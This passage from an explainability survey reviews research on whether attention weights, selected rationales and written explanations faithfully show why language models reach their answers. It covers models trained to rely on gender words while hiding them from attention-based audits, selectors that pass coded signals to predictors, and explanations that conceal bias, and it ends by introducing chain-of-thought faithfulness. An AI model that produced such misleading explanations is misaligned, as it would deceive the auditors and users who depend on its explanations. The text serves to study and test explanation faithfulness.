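They then changed only the attention weights in each trained BiLSTM model. In one test, they shuffled the weights among the tokens 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in output. For many texts the change was small, even when one token had originally received most of the attention. In another test, they searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical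 weights and about 0.69 for weights placed on entirely different tokens. For many texts, they found weights whose difference from the originals was close to that maximum.

A model gave one negative film review a score of 0.01, where 1 would be fully positive, and the heat map of its attention weights highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and still gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

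The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Changing the weights on their records often changed the output a great deal, probably because a few words in such a record are nearly enough to make the diagnosis.

### Erasing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They tested only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their importance to the output. They erased a vector by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1, then reran the rest of the model. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

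Erasing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, as expected if attention weights reflect importance. But in models that weighted whole sentences, neither erasure changed the final decision for 84% to 90% of documents, even though most had ten sentences or fewer. This is partly because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

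Serrano and Smith therefore also erased vectors cumulatively, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision changed. If the ranking is good, this should happen early. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with a ranking by gradient, meaning how fast the model's confidence in its decision changes with each weight. Attention usually did better than random. But in every model with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these 16 models, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures for more than half of all documents. Some models weighted hundreds of words at once, and their decisions often didn't change until a large fraction of those words had been erased, long after the ones highlighted in the heat map.

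Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder drew on only a few neighbours for each word's vector. Without any encoder they changed sooner still, and attention then ranked the vectors about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace's simple encoder had also made attention agree more closely with gradients. Both results suggest that much of the problem arises before the attention layer, when a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words across many vectors.

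### The case for the defence

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the experiments with replaced weights. A model computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that a different set of weights gives the same result. The experiments did not show that any trained model would produce such weights.

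They also rejected the assumption that an explanation must be unique. They wrote that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using BiLSTM classifiers. The simplest was to fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain. If the model does just as well, it didn't need attention, so the small effect of shuffling the weights is little evidence against attention as an explanation. They measured performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With equal weights, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another, so they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

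Next, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on short film-review sentences. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different adversarial weights for those patients were less impressive.

The third test asked whether the weights contain useful information. They built a small diagnostic network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and combined its results using weights taken from elsewhere. These are the F1 scores:

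| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's attention weights were better than those the diagnostic network learned. The adversarial weights were much worse, except on the anaemia records, where they differed less from the original weights.

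Those adversarial weights came from the fourth test, which replaced the search for new weights text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, a, to imitate the outputs of the original model, b, while computing different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where TVD is the difference between the two models' outputs, KL is the difference between their weights, and a larger λ puts more value on different weights. One set of parameters now had to work for every text.

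On all four remaining datasets, a second model matched the original's F1 with attention weights that differed by 0.4 to 0.5 on the Jensen–Shannon scale. Larger differences lowered F1 on some datasets but not on others. F1 was still 0.905 for long film reviews at a difference of 0.615, but for diabetes it fell to 0.690 at a difference of 0.646, slightly worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, though not as easy as the text-by-text search had suggested.

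### Which conclusions survive

The finding that attention weights correlate only weakly with other measures has held up, but it is not strong evidence against attention. Jain and Wallace warned that gradients and leave-one-out scores should not be treated as ground truth about a model. Neely and colleagues later found that established explanation methods generally agree only slightly with one another, so attention is not unusual in disagreeing with them.

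The adversarial weights show that different attention weights can produce the same output, but they don't show that the weights a model actually computed are unfaithful to it. The trained adversaries don't show this either, because they are different models. Like the X-ray classifiers A and B, a model and its trained adversary can reach the same output in different ways, so both could have faithful weights.

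For many texts, replacing the attention weights in these recurrent classifiers does not change the answer. This does refute a common way of reading the heat maps, since someone who sees "waste" highlighted is likely to think that the model would have answered differently had it put its weight elsewhere.

However, the diagnostic network is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary weights. The weights are larger for words that are informative on their own. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a second network, so it can't show how the BiLSTM used those words. The title *Attention is not Explanation* was therefore too strong as a general claim, and the evidence better fits Serrano and Smith's milder conclusion that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

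Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on what people want from one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of alternative attention weights is no objection. They agreed that anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation should worry about their adversarial models, which made similar predictions with different attention weights.

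### Training attention to mislead

That worry is greatest when someone has a reason to hide what a model uses. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes models trained to rely on certain words while giving those words almost no attention. In one task, the models used short biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians. Researchers had earlier checked occupation classifiers for gender bias by looking at the attention on words such as "she". To make gender a useful cue, Pruthi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data. In a second task, the models predicted the person's gender, which the team had labeled from the pronouns alone.

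They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

R = −λ log(1 − a),

where a is the total attention on the forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when those words receive half of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%. These are the results with λ = 0.1, with the share of attention on gender words in brackets:

| Task and model | Accuracy without gender words | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
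|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |

The gender task is the more convincing of the two, because a model does far worse when the pronouns are removed. A model that is always right must therefore be using them, yet an auditor would see almost no attention on the pronouns.

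The BiLSTM managed this by passing the gender information from the pronouns into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the team set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the model still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly. A simpler model with no encoder could not pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much larger vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their small weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 adds as much to the sum as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

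The penalty sometimes reduced accuracy. In one sentiment task, the team allowed attention only to an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, not to any of the review. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, though BERT's stayed above 90%. In English-to-German translation, cutting attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered BLEU only from 24.4 to 23.7. Cutting it to 1.1% lowered BLEU to 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a model with equal attention weights.

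Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students attention heat maps for 50 examples from each of three models that predict occupations. All three models were about 96% accurate and used gender to make predictions. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions, but 0% of those from either the model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method or the model trained with the penalty.

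The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary model scored 3.00 and the penalised model, which still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", scored 2.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary scored 1.00 because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. Three students are a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly.

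Pruthi and colleagues hid the cue deliberately, as Slack and colleagues did to fool LIME and SHAP. But even an ordinary BiLSTM passes information between words before the attention layer, so low attention on a word is poor evidence that the model ignores it.

### Later verdicts

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. Most papers in the debate were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and their implied reader was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods address that question directly and usually follow the whole path from input to output, while attention weights describe one point along it. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judged attention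 by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves.

This argument is persuasive about the purpose of attention weights, but it doesn't make saliency maps faithful. Bastings and Filippova endorsed no particular method and acknowledged that some are unreliable. They also thought it reasonable to study what attention does inside a model.

The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes results that depend heavily on the task. Vashishth and colleagues had found that altering attention weights does little harm to single-text classification but substantially degrades translation and tasks that compare two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) supports this, reporting that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention weights for question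 answering and inference. Much of the original evidence against attention as explanation came from single-text classification, where models rely on attention least.

The survey also covers attempts to make attention weights better explanations. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the vectors inside LSTM models were very similar, as in the two-token example above. They trained the models to keep the vectors distinct, and the attention weights became more faithful and more plausible.

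In their survey, Bibal and colleagues also recommend training attention to match the words that people mark as important, which can improve accuracy as well. I think this is a risky way to get explanations. Pruthi and colleagues showed that training can move attention almost anywhere without changing what a model uses, so matching human choices makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. Bibal and colleagues leave open how to measure the faithfulness of attention, and note that teams use tasks and models too varied to compare easily.

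### Interventions in transformers

Most of these experiments used one attention layer on top of a recurrent network. Current language models are transformers, which use attention in every layer. In the version that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, each token has three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of a token's query with every available key, divides these scores by a constant and applies the softmax to turn them into weights. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it produces 672 sets of attention weights for every input.

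These weights have the same ambiguity as the three-token example. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) explains that when the number of tokens in an input exceeds the length of a head's vectors, infinitely many sets of weights can give the same prediction. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) separates the part of the weights that has no effect on a head's output. BERT's heads give a lot of attention to a marker that separates pieces of text, and most of that attention turned out to be in that part.

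Researchers now often test attention heads by intervention, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They replace a head's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measure what changes. One team removed 79% of the 48 heads in a translation model, and its BLEU score fell by at most 0.15. Some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, and some with obscure patterns were essential.

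Removing a head is a better test than looking at its heat map, but it can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use, and other heads may compensate for the missing one. Removal also tests the head's whole contribution, including its values, so a large effect doesn't show that the tokens with the highest weights were the ones that mattered.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights in four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant to the pre-softmax scores of "function tokens" (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks), which raised the average attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. If attention measures importance, this should have changed the models' predictions in a consistent way.

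Dangal and Shakya found no effect in GPT-2 or the smallest LLaMA model. A larger LLaMA model seemed to get slightly worse, and in the fourth model, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses at different distances cancelled out. Yet the function tokens themselves did matter in some models. In OPT-1.3B, at 16 of the 21 distances tested, replacing prepositions with a neutral token did more damage than replacing the same number of content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors rather than through the amount of attention they receive.

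The experiment changed every head in every layer by the same constant, so a change aimed at one head might still have had a clear effect. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, but they also report null results at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds.

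## Highlighted passages and written reasons

A model can still use a word that has a low attention weight, because the information can reach the output by another route. To try to prevent this, some researchers built text models that pick out a passage, called a rationale, and compute the answer from that passage alone.

### Selecting a passage before answering

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and gives each word a mark z, which is 1 if the word goes into the rationale and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor receives only the words marked 1. Nobody shows the selector which words to choose. Training minimises

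(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where ŷ is the predictor's output and y is the correct rating. The λ₁ term charges for every selected word. The λ₂ term charges for every switch between selected and unselected words, so it favours phrases. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a text cost 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three separate words cost 3λ₁ + 6λ₂.

They tested the design on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's look, smell and palate. In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences discussed each aspect. When the selector for look kept 14% of the words, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about look, compared with 80.6% for an attention model that kept 13%.

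This design guarantees that the predictor uses only the rationale, because it never receives the rest of the text. The guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which reads the whole text. In ERASER, their benchmark of seven text datasets, DeYoung and colleagues nevertheless regarded such models as inherently faithful because the predictor sees only the rationale, and scored them only on how well their rationales matched human ones.

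### A comma that means "positive"

Suppose the selector works out the answer from the full review, then selects a comma if the answer is "positive" and a full stop if it is "negative". Through joint training, the predictor learns to read the punctuation. ("Lacing" is foam that clings to the glass.)

| Review | Selector's answer | Rationale | Predictor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark brown, with thick lacing. | positive | , | positive |
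| Dark brown, with no lacing. | negative | . | negative |

The system does well on the training objective because it is as accurate as the selector and its rationale is as short as possible. The predictor did use only the comma. But replacing "thick" with "no" changes the answer, even though neither word is in the rationale.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) called this failure degeneration and found signs of it. In reviews of beers' appearance, a model with Lei and colleagues' design tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. Most of the reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours as a code for "positive" and others for "negative". A reader would be unlikely to suspect a code, since colour is part of a beer's appearance. But the model was only 76.4%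 accurate, compared with 82.3% for one given the full text.

A better test is to train a separate network on the words that the selector left out. If the rationale contains the real evidence, the leftover words should be a poor guide to the answer. These are the results on a balanced set of beer reviews, where guessing gives about 50% and the full text gives 87.1%:

| How the words were chosen | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the leftover words |
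|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for informative leftovers | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the third row, a classifier predicts the label from the full text and passes that prediction to the selector. The rationales gave almost full accuracy, but the leftover words were more informative than those left by random selection. The rationales apparently held less ordinary evidence than random words did, so the predictor was probably relying on a code from the selector.

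The penalty in the last row comes from a third network, which learns to predict the label from the leftover words while the selector learns to make it fail. With this penalty, two people who saw only the leftover words said 54.0% of the time that they couldn't tell whether the review was positive, compared with 43.5% for Lei and colleagues' design. The penalty leads the selector to put more of the evidence in the rationale, but it doesn't ensure that the predictor uses this evidence as a reader would.

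### Hidden answers

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg tested three select-then-predict designs for hidden signals. They trained a network to predict a model's answer from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' design, the network was correct for 69.1% of film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% of news articles (chance is 25%). It did no better than chance on reports of medical trials.

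The length of the selected text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters also helped to predict the answer. On film reviews, they gave 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for the same counts over the full text. The paper acknowledges that none of this proves the predictor used such signals. Positive and negative reviews might have their telling phrases in different places. The results do show that these designs don't rule out a code.

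The selector can also mislead without using a code. In the paper's example, a film review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector trained to imitate human highlights has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes the predictor only "disappointed", a word people would accept as a reason. The predictor then outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the output positive, but someone reading the rationale would think the model had simply misinterpreted "disappointed".

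Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to the roles that readers assign to a highlight. Readers may take it as a summary that the model based its answer on, or as evidence for an answer the model had already reached. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the predictor first answer from the full text. The selector then finds a passage, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from the passage alone. This also avoids the loss of accuracy seen with Lei and colleagues' design, where models made 7% to 160% more errors on nine datasets than similar models that read the full text.

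The check guarantees only that the passage supports the answer. If the predictor outputs "negative" for "disappointed" alone, that word passes, and the explanation is accurate but incomplete because it omits "Iran".

### Agreement with human highlights

ERASER's datasets come with passages that people marked as supporting the correct answer. To compare a selected passage with a marked one, DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of words the two share by the number of words that appear in either, and count a match if the result is above 0.5. If each passage has five words and they share four, the result is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues measure how highly the human-marked words rank, with 1 as a perfect score.

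They report this agreement, which measures plausibility, separately from comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence after someone deletes the top-ranked words.

| Method | Medical trials: agreement | Medical trials: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.385 | 0.142 |
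| LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.259 | 0.058 |

On the medical trials, attention agreed with the human highlights far better than any other method did. But deleting the words it ranked highest affected the model no more than deleting random ones. The model was poor at this task, with an F1 of 0.429, so it may have had no clear reasons for any method to find. On film reviews, where the model was very accurate, the three methods still ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. But LIME did best on both when the task was to check factual claims.

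Human highlights can also serve as training data. Training Lei and colleagues' design on them raised its word-level agreement with human highlights from 0.379 to 0.692 on sentence pairs from natural language inference. As with attention weights trained to match human choices, the higher score is not evidence that the rationales became more faithful.

### Learning to write reasons from people

A highlight can only point to words already in the input. Researchers call an explanation in the model's own sentences a free-text explanation, and it can add information that the input lacks. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", and the human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates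 a good time. The question doesn't contain this common knowledge, so the explanation has to add it.

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built an early system of this kind to explain why a photograph shows a particular species of bird. They distinguished explanations of how a network reaches its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation") from justifications that cite visible evidence ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justifications because they thought these were more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

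The data contained 11,788 bird photographs with five human descriptions each. One part of the training objective rewarded the writing network for predicting each next word of a human description. The other rewarded sentences from which a separate text classifier could identify the species. Neither part depended on how the image classifier recognised the bird. The writing network also received the predicted species, which could help it tell a red eye from a red eyebrow. But this also let it mention a red eye because the species usually has one, whether or not the eye affected the classification.

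Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected written reasons for a dataset of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. A worker saw each pair with its correct label, which says whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The worker marked the essential words and then explained the label. One model learned to produce both a label and an explanation by minimising

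L = αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation,

where L_label penalises wrong labels and L_explanation penalises differences from the worker's wording. The workers were explaining the correct answer and never saw a model's reasoning, so L_explanation rewards a model for writing what a person would write. Doctors' reports would likewise train both X-ray classifiers, A and B, to write "because of the opacity", although this is misleading for A.

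Similarity to human wording didn't even ensure that the explanations made sense. The model's explanations scored 22.4 on BLEU, almost the same as the 22.5 that one worker's explanations scored against those of other workers. But when Camburu and colleagues read the explanations for 80 pairs that the model had labelled correctly, they judged only 34.7% correct.

They also tried the written counterpart of select-then-predict, in which one network writes an explanation and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. The best version gave correct explanations for 64.3% of the pairs they checked, while label accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. They trained the two networks separately, so the networks couldn't develop a private code. But as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, the first network must implicitly predict a label before it can write an explanation for it, and the explanation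 doesn't describe how the network makes that prediction.

An explanation alone is also often not enough to answer a question. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed this with CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations. A network given only the explanation and the answer options was 84.8% accurate, and adding the question raised this to 90.4%. On a later version of the dataset, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.6% to 80.8%.

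Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, examined a model with separate modules for answering questions about images and for explaining the answers. Besides the answering module's features, the explanation module received the question and the predicted answer, so it could write a reason without using the features. Ambsdorf removed the extra inputs one after another and measured whether the same parts of the input mattered to the answer and the explanation. The match improved only for the text, and only on one of the two datasets.

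### Contradictions and noise

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the explanations of the e-SNLI model that explains before it predicts. For each explanation, they wrote contradictory statements, for example by deleting "not". A second network, trained to work backwards from explanations to inputs, turned each statement into a new second sentence for the pair. They then gave the new pair to the original model and checked whether its explanation matched the contradictory statement word for word.

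For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the model explained one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct contradictions. In a sample of these, about 82% came from realistic sentences, which suggests that roughly 443 of the 540 did. A manual search found none.

Contradictory explanations show that something is wrong but don't identify the fault. Suppose a model answers one question about a photograph "because there is a dog" and another "because there is no dog". It may have detected the dog only when processing the first question. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would be in the model's perception. In the e-SNLI experiment, the model computed its label from the explanation, so "Snowboarding is not done outside" states a false premise that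 the model used, but doesn't describe how the model came to write it.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether disturbing a model's input affects its labels and explanations together, as it should if the same computation produces both. They trained T5, a Google language model, to write a label and an explanation together. They then added random noise to the numbers representing the input words, increasing its variance in steps of 5. On CoS-E, both the labels and the explanations stayed stable up to a variance of 15. At 20, label accuracy collapsed and the explanations stopped helping another model find the right answer.

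They also used gradients to find the words that mattered most to the label, then removed those words and retrained the model. This made the explanations worse than removing random words did. Removing the words that mattered most to the explanation likewise made the labels less accurate.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test seems particularly easy to pass, because noise that makes the input unreadable would ruin both the label and the explanation, even if the model computed the label one way and invented the explanation another way. The removal test has a similar weakness, because a person's explanation would often cite the words that determine the correct label.

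### Predicting the model from its explanation

A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs. An explanation should therefore help an observer who sees the input predict the model's answer. This differs from matching human reasons because the observer has to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong.

An explanation can let someone predict the answer without explaining anything, as in "The answer is B because B fits best." Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, say that an explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the input. Leaking isn't necessarily a fault, since they estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. But it can make it hard to tell whether the content of the explanation helps.

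Their measure, LAS, separates the explanations that leak from those that don't. In each group, it takes the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. It then gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½(gain for leaking explanations + gain for others).

For example, an observer might see ten explanations, eight of which leak:

| | Eight leaking explanations | Two others |
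|---|---|---|
| Correct from the input alone | 6 | 2 |
| Correct with the explanation | 8 | 1 |
| Gain | +0.25 | −0.50 |

With the explanations, the observer's correct predictions rise from eight to nine overall. But the LAS is −0.125, because the explanations that didn't give the answer away were misleading.

Hase and colleagues used another T5 model as the observer and compared four ways of generating explanations. Either one model writes both answer and explanation, or a separate model writes explanations that go to the answering model as extra input. In each case, the explanation may be written with or without a given answer to argue for. These are the results on e-SNLI, with LAS in percentage points:

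| Explanations | BLEU | Observer's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| One model, no answer given | 19.5 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
| One model, answer given | 19.4 | 100.0% | 4.3 |
| Separate models, no answer given | 20.0 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| Separate models, answer given | 20.9 | 99.8% | 6.7 |

The four methods' explanations were about equally similar to human ones as measured by BLEU, but their LAS scores differed by more than 22 points. Explanations written for a given answer helped the observer about as much as human ones did, with a margin of error of roughly four points.

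The three lead researchers also played the observer for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with T5's (a correlation of 0.53), but their scores for individual explanations agreed less (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality had little relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

Even a high LAS is limited evidence of faithfulness, because the observer predicts outputs only for unaltered inputs. For example, the explanation "Because of the opacity" could help an observer predict a high score from either X-ray classifier, A or B.

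### The word-insertion test

Atanasova and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, changed inputs by adding words. Their test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or a few words into the input.
3. Run the model again, and continue only if the answer has changed.
4. Look for the inserted words in the new explanation. If they are missing, count the explanation as unfaithful.

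Suppose a model is given the sentences "A woman walks her dog in the park" and "A woman is outdoors", and predicts that the first entails the second. After the word "tired" is added to make the second sentence "A tired woman is outdoors", the model predicts that the first neither entails nor contradicts it. The explanation "We don't know that she is tired" passes the test because it mentions the added word, while "Not every park is outdoors" fails because it doesn't.

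Atanasova and colleagues inserted words in two ways. They put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and they used an editor, a helper model trained to insert words that change the answer. The editor changed the answer more often, but when a random insertion changed it, the explanation was more likely to omit the inserted words. The editor found unfaithful explanations for at most 46.38% of inputs, on CoS-E. Combining both methods raised the highest figure to 59.04%.

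The 46.38% came from a design in which a separate model writes the explanation before the answering model runs. Receiving the explanation as input clearly didn't make the answering model rely on it. None of the four designs, the same ones Hase and colleagues compared, was consistently more faithful than the others.

These percentages count an input if any of the attempted insertions exposes an omission, so a longer search can only raise them. They don't mean that half of a model's everyday explanations are unfaithful. A word-for-word check can also miss a paraphrase, such as "exhausted" for "tired". An inserted word may also act indirectly, by changing how the model interprets another word that the explanation does mention.

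Atanasova and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, by building a new input from the reasons in an explanation. If those reasons were enough for the answer, the model should give the same answer to the new input. This second test can expose unfaithful explanations that the first one misses, because it checks the reasons an explanation includes as well as what it leaves out.

The insertion test has a more basic flaw, which is that an explanation can pass by mentioning everything. A model that copied the whole input into its explanation would never omit an inserted word. Siegel and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024, in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They measure how far an insertion moves the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers:

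shift = ½ Σ |probability before − probability after|,

where the sum runs over all the answers. If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the shift is 0.3. The original test would ignore this insertion because the top answer stays the same.

The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Here is an example with four insertions:

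| Insertion | Shift | Mentioned by a selective model | Mentioned by a model that copies the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.1 | no | yes |

The correlation for the selective model is 0.94. The copying model gets no credit because it mentions every insertion, so its mentions don't show which ones mattered. However, the corrected score describes a model's explanations as a group, so it can't be used to determine whether any particular one is faithful.

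### Language models explaining their own answers

The models in the early experiments learned to explain from thousands of human examples. Current language models can explain an answer when asked, without such training. The explanation is also generated text, and the model may produce it without any access to the computation behind the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that such explanations are hard to evaluate because the actual reasoning is usually unknown. Researchers therefore still rely on changing inputs.

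*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the insertion test to compare ways of generating explanations. A GPT model writes 20 insertions for each input, which gives more natural sentences than picking random words from a list. But the test still counts an explanation as unfaithful only if the insertion changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. A method could therefore look more faithful just because its explanations are longer and mention more of the input.

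People also tend to give reasons in terms of concepts rather than single words. A doctor, for example, would cite a patient's age or symptoms. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues had one language model rewrite questions to change a single concept, then measured how much this affected another model's answers. They compared the effect with how often the second model's explanations implied that the concept mattered.

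On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of a person's identity on the answer. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. These results are more useful to an auditor than an overall failure rate because they identify the subjects on which a model's explanations are unreliable. However, they depend on the model that rewrites the questions changing one concept without altering the others.

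Another approach is to guide the written explanation with highlights of the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* develops methods for doing this, so that the text follows what influenced the model. Any errors in the highlights carry over into the explanation.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a check that edits the explanation instead of the original question. A model first answers a question using only the explanation. It then makes the smallest edit to the explanation that is meant to change its answer to a different one, and answers again from the edited text. If the second answer isn't the intended one, the model was wrong about what would change its own answer. Passing is weaker evidence, because the model only has to edit and read the text consistently, which it could do even if the explanation had nothing to do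 with how it first reached the answer.

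## Does chain-of-thought mention what changed the answer?

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it may write a reason that had no part in producing that answer. Chain-of-thought seems to avoid this problem because the model writes its reasoning steps before its answer. The model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so the steps become part of the input it uses to compute the answer.

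Users first obtained chains-of-thought by putting worked examples in the prompt, as Wei and colleagues did in 2022, or by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now also train reasoning models, which write long chains-of-thought by default. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is adjusted to make the rewarded attempts more likely. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, note that the rewards for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, depended mainly on whether the final answer to a maths or coding problem was right, not on the steps.

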